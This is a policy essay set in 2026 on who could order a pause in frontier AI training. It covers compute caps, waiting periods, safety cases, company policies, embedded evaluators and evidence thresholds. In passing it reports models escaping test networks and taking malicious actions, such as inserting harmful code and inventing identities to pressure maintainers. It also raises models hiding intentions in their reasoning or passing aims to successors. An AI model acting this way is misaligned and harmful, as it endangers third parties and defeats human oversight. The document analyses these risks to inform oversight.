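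However, a large panel that works by consensus would probably call for a halt too late. Ressa described the July report as the floor of the members' concern, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A call to stop every frontier developer would be more contested than anything in that report. By the time 40 members from 37 countries agreed on it, the danger would probably be obvious to everyone else. Simple majority voting would be faster, but governments could cite the dissenters as a reason to ignore the result.

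A premature call could also undermine the trust that makes the panel's descriptions useful. If developers halted work for three months on its advice and the suspected fault proved harmless, they would be slower to believe its next finding, even a factual one. This risk seems too high for what a call would add, since governments that have attached a pause to a threshold don't need the panel's advice to stop, and the rest can disregard it.

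Bengio chairs one panel, co-chairs the other and argues in public for strict regulation. His reputation helps both panels get attention, but governments shouldn't count agreement between them as two fully independent opinions. A critic who distrusts his politics may also distrust both panels' findings, even if Bengio carefully separates his roles.

### Why a yearly report cannot start a pause

A panel that reports once a year will usually warn too late, whatever it is allowed to say. The figures in the UN panel's July report ran only through May. On 9 July, eight days after the report was published, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. The next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If a developer had found a dangerous fault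 in June 2026, the annual reports wouldn't have covered it for about 11 months, during which the developer could have trained and released several more models.

Shorter publications let scientific panels respond a little faster. Bengio's team at the International AI Safety Report issued two updates in the autumn of 2025 because the field was changing too fast for one report a year. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in appeared exactly two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. That is quick for a scientific assessment and would be soon enough to learn from an accident, but if a pause had depended on the brief, every developer could have carried on training in the meantime.

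To act faster, a panel would need information before the public had it. The UN panel had no right to hear about OpenAI's internal warning in June, or to demand records later. Its members relied on what the two companies disclosed, METR's independent investigation and wider research. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and there is usually none on a fault that an engineer has just found.

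Suppose governments set up a small emergency committee alongside the UN panel, and their laws require developers to cooperate with it. Developer A's model escapes from its test network on a Monday. A has 24 hours to report the escape, even if its staff aren't sure how serious it is. On Tuesday the chair calls seven specialists from a roster, who have already passed security checks, signed confidentiality agreements and shown that they have no stake in A or its rivals. By Friday they have the logs and supervised access to the model, and they can question A's engineers. If A withholds its records, the rules let the committee presume that the model crossed the threshold.

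The committee then has a week to decide whether the model did what the threshold describes, in which case A has to stop. It also has to decide in that week whether the cause is likely to be present in the models of B, C and D, in which case they have to stop too. This will be harder, because the committee would have to compare training methods that each company keeps secret. It might reasonably impose a short pause on everybody while it investigated, with a time limit like the one on the WHO's recommendations. The committee would publish its reasons and any dissent, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

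A level of alarm below a full pause would also help. Until recently, the WHO could only declare an emergency or not, and some health experts wanted an intermediate warning for cases like the early days of COVID-19. An AI committee unsure about A's model could order every developer to contain similar tests more strictly, which would cost them far less than stopping their training runs. Having this option would make members less afraid of raising a false alarm and developers less determined to fight the committee.

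The UN panel could take on part of this work now. It can form working groups and publish briefs at any time, so a few members could prepare to assess the next serious incident within days of it happening. The panel might also be able to certify that a model had crossed a threshold set by governments without breaching its non-prescriptive mandate, since the governments would have chosen the consequence. But the General Assembly can't oblige companies to open their records, so access would depend on national laws or the developers' consent. The mandate also excludes military AI. If A's model escaped while A was testing it for an army, the panel would have no authority to investigate, even though the same model might be running under another name in the offices of B's customers.

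## Fixed limits instead of a body that judges

Every pause authority described so far would have to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, probably within days and while the developer disputes the evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone can do this reliably yet. It would rather have the US government slow all American developers now, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous model. Every developer would face the same numerical limit, so officials would have less room to punish a company they disliked.

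*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this kind of fixed limit unconditional pacing. Conditional pacing takes effect only after a trigger, such as a failed evaluation, so it might stop one company and not another.

### Counting computing power

The group's main proposal is to cap the share of its computing power that a developer may spend on making its models more capable, or "capability research". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) starts with verified disclosure, because outsiders can't check a cap without knowing what a developer's chips are doing. A developer logs every job its chips run and converts the different kinds of chip into a common unit. AI tools and human reviewers then sort the jobs. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. The developer publishes the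 resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the effect of a cap with two imaginary disclosures:

| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including training | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
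| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds back into training counts towards the cap, so the first two rows of the last column add up to 20%.

Suppose developer A owns the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which supply about 100 million chip-hours in two weeks. The cap allows 20 million hours of capability research, and A reports the figures in the last column. The auditor first checks that the hours in A's log match the number of chips it owns, since A could hide a training run by leaving its hours out, and finds that they do. The auditor then picks 30 projects at random from those A has labelled "other research", which total 11 million hours, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

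One of them is a 3-million-hour safety test of coding agents. A's models solved programming problems, and, according to the log, the solutions went into the training data for A's next model. Those hours were capability research, so A's true share is 23% and it has broken the cap. A couldn't have hidden the work by splitting it into a hundred small projects, because it would still have made up 3 million of the 11 million hours, and about eight of the 30 draws would have landed on it.

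It would be harder to catch a false log or settle an honest dispute about a label. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if developers tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, A could report 20% while spending 26%. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are work done on computers outside the company and capability research labeled as something else. Both can occur without a deliberate lie, because a developer's staff have a strong incentive to read the definitions generously. Dean and Larsen want the figures included in financial disclosures as soon as possible, so that developers face real liability for misreporting.

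An "intelligence explosion" is a burst of very rapid progress once AI does most AI research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay it by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement.

In August the AI Futures Project had suggested setting minimum shares of computing power for certain uses instead of a cap. Developers might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The auditor would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. Raising the minimum for customers to 100% would completely pause the training of new models, without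 anyone having to make a finding of danger.

The group would also limit which models developers can use for AI research. In August it suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A compute cap slows work at once, while this rule matters more later, when new models would otherwise speed up research the most. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the group's members, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), rate caps as equal or slightly better and would ideally have both.

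### The argument against safety cases

The main alternative to fixed limits is pacing based on safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer would have to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if it couldn't. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar approach, with capability thresholds beyond which a developer must prove that its safeguards are adequate before going further, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026).

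On the same day the AI Futures Project published the opposing case, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Its central argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe.
2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on contestable judgments instead of agreed standards.
3. There will be heavy pressure to let AI development continue.
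4. Auditors will therefore approve weak cases, and dangerous models will go ahead with a stamp of approval.

The argument depends mostly on the pressure on auditors to approve, because without it strict auditors could reject every case and stop the whole industry. Westover lists pausing for too long as a smaller risk of the approach. Nobody has run such a system, so the claim that auditors would give way is a forecast, but it is believable because a developer could lose a lot from a rejection. Politicians choosing a cap would also face pressure, but they would at least choose it once, in public, without a finished model waiting for their decision.

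Westover also argues that stopping dangerous deployments wouldn't be enough even if auditors never made a mistake. Thieves could steal the methods behind a model that its developer never released. Waiting until a model is nearly dangerous is also risky, because stopping may take longer than expected. A developer that slows down today gives other countries better evidence of its intentions than one that promises to stop later. If a bad result can halt its work, a developer also has less reason to run difficult tests or release its models, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

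Westover thinks the evidence already shows that full speed is unsafe, citing the Hugging Face incident and an October break-in at Anthropic by Cathedral, a security start-up. Both are good reasons to slow down, but a legislator can't use them to determine whether the right cap is 20%, 10% or zero.

In August the AI Futures Project had been much more favorable to safety cases. Its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on each company's risk, for example about 1% a month, enforced by outside assessors. It pointed out that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is least useful. A risk limit might also lead a developer to choose a safer design, such as one that keeps the model's reasoning readable, even if it costs more, while a cap gives it no reason to do so.

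The group's position changed less than the November title suggests. The August paper already warned that developers would pressure assessors and that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. It recommended starting with simpler limits because risk assessment needed preparation. By November, it had become popular to propose using safety cases immediately, and the group no longer trusted the people who would carry them out to achieve the benefits it had described. Westover still wants governments to develop a science of risk assessment and eventually use it to decide how fast AI should advance.

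### Amodei's waiting period

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after training it. A qualified agency could later increase the wait substantially, according to the passage Lifland quotes from Amodei's November essay.

Say developer A finishes training a model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, A can test the model and use it for safety research straight away, but can't use it for capability research until 30 April. A's researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the advantage the new one would have given them. The next model then arrives a little later, and the delays add up because it has its own wait.

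Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of such a limit on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time, and interprets the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that the dangerous period will last six more generations of Claude. Even if each wait delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

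Two modelling exercises have estimated how much time a waiting period would gain:

| Length of wait | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

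Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He calls this generous because the proposal covers only significantly more capable models. His figures are medians from a very wide range of outcomes. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is modest because the best model a developer may still use is only slightly behind the newest one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hoped for in his September essay.

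The exercises broadly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so an error in the model would affect them equally. The estimates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is smaller than the model assumes, a wait would gain less time but would also be less necessary.

Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in starting Anthropic's next training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and apply the improvements when the run begins.

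The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would make the wait stricter. A model couldn't help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. This would give outsiders time to find its faults before it influenced the next model. But if an agency could also block releases, a model it kept off the market could never be used to build another.

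### Whether fixed rules can replace a judge

Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that calling for pacing is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it. A waiting period has obvious loopholes. Developer A might hire another firm to produce training data with A's new model, or do its research with a competitor's latest model. It might also improve its models in many steps, each too small to count as significant. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) closes the third loophole by comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small steps add up. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Closing the other two loopholes requires auditors who can account for all of A's computing power, which is why Lifland considers verified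 disclosure necessary for waiting periods as well as caps.

A percentage cap also allows more capability research as developers buy more chips. If a developer triples its computing power in a year, a 15% cap allows as much of this research as a 45% cap would have allowed at the start. Westover suggests fixing the limit at 10% of what a company was spending on computing power at the end of 2026. An equal percentage cap also lets a company with five times as many chips as its rival do five times as much research.

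The limits may also restrict the wrong thing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, giving safety research some of the customers' share early on cuts this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The result assumes that regulators will accept only a limited loss of services to customers and a limited delay to new capabilities, so it doesn't show that a long slowdown would be useless. But it counts against Larsen and Dean's example, in which most of the computing power freed by the cap goes to customers.

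The most serious objection is that a fixed limit takes no account of actual danger. A cap on capability research or a waiting period would probably have allowed the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, since both leave room for safety testing. The AI Futures Project argued in August that if a developer catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, slowing down helps, but the developer needs to withdraw the model. Somebody would still have to be able to order a withdrawal in an emergency, so fixed limits can reduce but not eliminate the judgments a pause authority has to make.

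Someone also has to change the limits. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait. An agency that could extend it from 90 days to 900 would have much of a pause authority's power, although developers could still use old models to help train new ones. The agency would have to justify each extension with the uncertain evidence about risk that fixed limits were supposed to make unnecessary. annawang would have a legislative body set the wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. This would leave an agency less discretion, but a legislature may take months to agree on a longer wait when models suddenly improve.

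## Leaving the decision to stop with each developer

Every frontier developer already has people who can shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The simplest alternative to a pause authority is to leave the decision with them, so that each company continues to choose when to stop and restart its own work.

### The case for deciding in-house

A developer can act within minutes. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has brought in monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the work pauses automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. A developer can also make larger judgments quickly. In August, OpenAI told the public that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model, a conclusion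 it had reached only the night before. Even the emergency committee imagined earlier would have needed more than a week.

The developer also knows its own system best. If developer A's model suddenly gets better at breaking into networks, A's engineers know what they changed in its training that week. For an outside body to find out, A would have to reveal methods it hides from its rivals. Each outsider who sees those methods is another person a spy could approach.

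Leaving the decision with several companies limits the damage from one bad judgment. If a central body wrongly clears a training method, companies A, B and C may all keep using it, and if it raises a false alarm, all three lose months. Some people also dislike concentrated control for its own sake. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker responded to Amodei's September essay by writing that he doesn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence". The article is about distrust of the leading AI companies, but Baker's objection applies at least as well to a body that could halt all of them.

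A's staff know its model and can act quickly, which is a good reason to let them shut it down at once but a much weaker reason to let A decide three weeks later that training can safely resume. By then an outside body would have had time to examine the evidence, and A would be under growing pressure to restart. Staff also don't always use their power to stop. OpenAI's on-call team, for example, let the June evaluation continue after a warning. Even when A does stop, its decision doesn't require B to stop.

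Some American officials oppose a slowdown no matter who orders it. Policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, since developers of open-weight models there are closing the gap, as Axios reported in the summer. Trump's adviser David Sacks has repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture". According to Olson, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also pointed out that the leading companies could use a slowdown to preserve their lead.

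The argument that pausing helps China is stronger against a general pause than against one company's decision to stop. If Anthropic stops alone, OpenAI and Google can maintain the American lead, but a pause imposed by an American authority would let Chinese developers gain on all three. How much that mattered would depend on the length of the pause and the size of the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

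### Who decides under the companies' policies

In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

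Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They base it on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, usually just receive the decision. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little risk because rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

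Outside reviewers can read a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to publish their comments. They may dispute Anthropic's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they can't block a decision, and Anthropic may decide before they finish. The company must commission a review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only when a model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that matters for judging the risk.

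Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could replace its whole research staff. Its promises then depend on its competitors:

- If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
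- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in cases where it has made no such promise, but a careless competitor close behind is probably the most dangerous of these cases. It is also a likely one, since American frontier companies are usually within a few months of one another.

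Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI can't deploy a model with "high" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

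Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leaves decisions to internal bodies. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google said it aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but did not give them a veto.

All three companies judge for themselves what their rivals are doing, usually without access to the rivals' unreleased models. If two companies each wait for evidence that the other is being careful, neither will slow down, even if both want to. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

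### Three stops in 2026

OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models it was preparing to deploy. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, along with many experiments involving Astra or cybersecurity that had yet to meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A competitor that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for research.

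On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at this threshold, but the framework allows work to continue with sufficient safeguards, and the company kept preparing Astra for release. OpenAI itself decided both that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were sufficient.

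Anthropic's first pause also followed safety incidents, two of which came to light in late July, one during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It found that its Mythos 5 model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic has since cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Nolan reports that it has also built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a human.

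No incident prompted Anthropic's second stop. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay doesn't apply to the company's other research (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

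Outsiders can't easily tell how much work a company has given up by pausing. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a sham, which is plausible but relies on an employee taking a large personal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wants pacing that is predictable and verifiable across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

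The three stops count against the claim that no company can slow down alone without losing too much. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently can for a few weeks. But their summer pauses came close together, which limited how much either could lose to the other, and none of the stops has yet shown what a company would do if a rival pulled far ahead.

### What embedded evaluators may do

Both companies have given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without the company's consent. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting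 firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests for behaviour such as deception. Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

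Even limited access of this kind can reveal things that ordinary outside testing misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

None of the announced roles includes the power to stop work. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the safety of the company's models "remains our responsibility". If an evaluator thought a training run at A was dangerous, it could warn A's managers and publish its concerns. That might embarrass A into stopping, but A could also finish the run first.

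Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair criticism of METR as a regulator, but it undervalues inspection. Evaluators who can see the training schedule could at least tell the public whether Anthropic's six-week delay was genuine.

A developer could let its evaluators suspend a training run for 72 hours while the board examined their evidence. This would not require a new law or a rival's consent. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced anything like it.

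### Would both companies sign if the other did?

The reason companies give most openly for not binding themselves to stop is that they fear falling behind competitors. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow development alone without regulators' involvement. A contract could remove that fear in some circumstances.

A and B are deciding whether to sign a contract under which they must stop whenever a neutral body finds a dangerous fault common to their models. Suppose the body has found one. The figures are invented and count only each company's own gains and losses, in billions of dollars:

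- Each company earns 10 if neither stops or falls behind and there is no accident.
- Stopping costs a company 2 in delayed sales.
- A company that stops alone loses another 4 to its rival.
- The fault could cause an accident that hurts both companies. The expected loss for each is 6 if both continue, 3 if only one does and nothing if both stop.

| | B signs | B doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 11 |
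| **A doesn't sign** | A earns 11, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns more by refusing, whether or not B signs. If B signs, A earns 11 by refusing and 8 by signing. If B refuses, A earns 4 by refusing and 1 by signing. B is in the same position, so both refuse and each earns 4.

If the contract takes effect only when both companies have signed, A can no longer get 11 by staying out after B signs, because its refusal would leave B free to continue as well. A earns 8 by signing and 4 by refusing, so it signs. B has the same reason to sign, so both companies accept a binding trigger that each would have rejected on its own.

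The condition doesn't help if the companies think the danger is small. If the expected loss from an accident were 1 when both continued, each would earn 9 by continuing and 8 by stopping, and neither would sign. Society might still want them to stop, since the table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

A competitor outside the contract can also remove the others' reason to sign it. Suppose D in China keeps working. It takes 4 from each of the others if they stop, and its accident risk lowers each one's payoff by 3 whatever they do. A and B then end up with 1 each whether they stop or continue, so they gain nothing by signing. This fits Fudan University's reading of Anthropic's June proposal, in which frontier developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, under verification. A and B would lose less to D if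 D were far behind or the pause were short.

### The reasons that remain

Companies may also refuse to sign because they distrust the body that would decide. In the example, each company gains 4 from stopping together when the fault is real and loses 2 when the alarm is false. A company therefore gains on average from signing as long as fewer than two-thirds of the orders are false alarms. It can tolerate many honest mistakes, but if it expects the body to favour its rival, it will want a much lower share of false alarms.

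Olson reports that industry sceptics consider METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic unacceptable to competitors. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. OpenAI still chose METR as one of its assessors, but it would probably be much warier of letting METR halt its training than of allowing inspections.

The companies themselves cite legal risk. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. The main concern is antitrust law. But antitrust risk can't explain why developer A hasn't given its own evaluators the power to order a 72-hour stop, because doing so would involve no agreement with developer B.

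Secrecy doesn't explain why each developer keeps the decision to stop, either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. But METR's team already has access to much of this information and wouldn't need to see more to halt a run. Secrecy is a better argument against a shared body, which might have to explain to one developer why another's model had failed.

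Observers mostly infer the role of investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a record sale that raised $81 billion. A long stop could cost those investors a lot. Olson attributes a September dip in global markets to four leading companies' endorsement of a possible pause. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' profits. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for that mission. Duties to investors therefore make it harder to hand over the decision to stop, but don't forbid it.

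The companies' best reason for keeping the decision to stop is that no credible body exists to take it over. Anthropic pointed out in September that evaluators embedded in companies had no standards for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled funding. The industry's planned standards authority hasn't launched. OpenAI also objects to private bodies, and argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

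That is a good reason not to give an untested organisation control over the whole industry. But it is partly circular, because a body will struggle to attract good staff and build a reputation while developers give it nothing to decide. It also doesn't explain why companies withhold the power to order even a three-day stop, which would barely set them back, from evaluators they already trust with their internal tools. The most likely explanation is that managers want to make the final decision about their own training runs, but that is an inference, and neither company has given it as a reason.

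## Whether the evidence can support an order to stop

A pause authority would need stronger evidence than a worried manager does, because its order would also stop companies whose models have shown no fault. It would have to show that one developer's model is probably dangerous and that the other developers' models probably share the danger. The evidence for the second claim is usually much weaker.

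### What evidence about one model shows about the others

A capability test measures one model under the tester's conditions, but the result often predicts what rival models can do. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed around a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, any developer that improves its models' programming should expect their hacking to improve too. In AISI's tests, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months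 earlier.

Incidents show what a model has done, though sometimes under odd conditions. In the AISI tests that went wrong in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to the security company Aviatrix. The models tried to slip harmful code into real open-source projects and invented online identities to press the maintainers to approve it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour but told CyberScoop it hadn't expected anything so severe.

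Incidents at several companies are the best evidence for a general order. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. As with the Hugging Face break-in, the cause could be shared training methods or careless security. OpenAI says that in one case its testing partner, Irregular, meant to keep the models offline but misconfigured the environment. Requiring every developer and tester to secure their test networks would fix that without a pause in training.

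A failed safeguard is the easiest kind of evidence to check on other developers' models. If a user finds a way around the filters on one developer's model, a tester can try the same method on a rival's public model the same day. But a bypass matters only if the model can do something dangerous without its filters, and even then it is a stronger reason to restrict access than to halt training.

When auditors reject one company's safety case, they may have found a danger or just a bad argument. The rejection affects another company only if that company relies on the same argument. Suppose both companies claim that they would notice a model's bad intentions in its written reasoning. If the auditors show that such models can hide their intentions, both safety cases fail.

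Forecasts apply to the whole industry, but they don't identify a fault in any particular model. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, an eight-month doubling makes the tasks nearly three times as long, while a 4.7-month doubling makes them almost six times as long. This difference is a good reason to prepare a pause procedure early, but it provides little basis for deciding which training run to stop.

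A whistleblower can reveal something no test would, such as that developer A failed an evaluation and kept the result from its auditor. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies might be enough to verify how developers use their computing power. But an employee of A rarely knows much about developer B, and may have misunderstood what happened or have a grievance. The authority should use such a report to demand records from A, and perhaps to ask B the same questions, before it orders any developer to stop.

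### From a failed test to a decision

Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones fail a safety test. Out of 1,000 models, 45 of the 50 dangerous ones would fail, and so would 95 of the 950 safe ones. A model that fails would therefore have about a 32% chance of being dangerous (45 out of 140).

If a second test had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 40 dangerous models and 10 safe ones would fail both. This raises the chance that a failing model is dangerous to 81%. If both tests wrongly fail the same safe models, the second failure adds no evidence that a model is dangerous.

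B hasn't taken any test, so the authority can't say anything about B's model without knowing how often rivals' models share a danger. Suppose B's model has a 50% chance of being dangerous if A's is, and about a 3% chance if A's is safe, which keeps the overall rate at 5%.

| A's results | Chance that A's model is dangerous | Chance that B's model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | 5% |
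| One pass | 0.6% | 3% |
| One failure | 32% | 18% |
| Two independent failures | 81% | 41% |

Whether 18% is enough to stop B depends on the costs. The authority should order a pause when

$$p > \frac{C}{e \times M}$$

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *C* is the cost of pausing it, *M* is the damage if it is dangerous and nobody stops it, and *e* is the share of that damage a pause would prevent.

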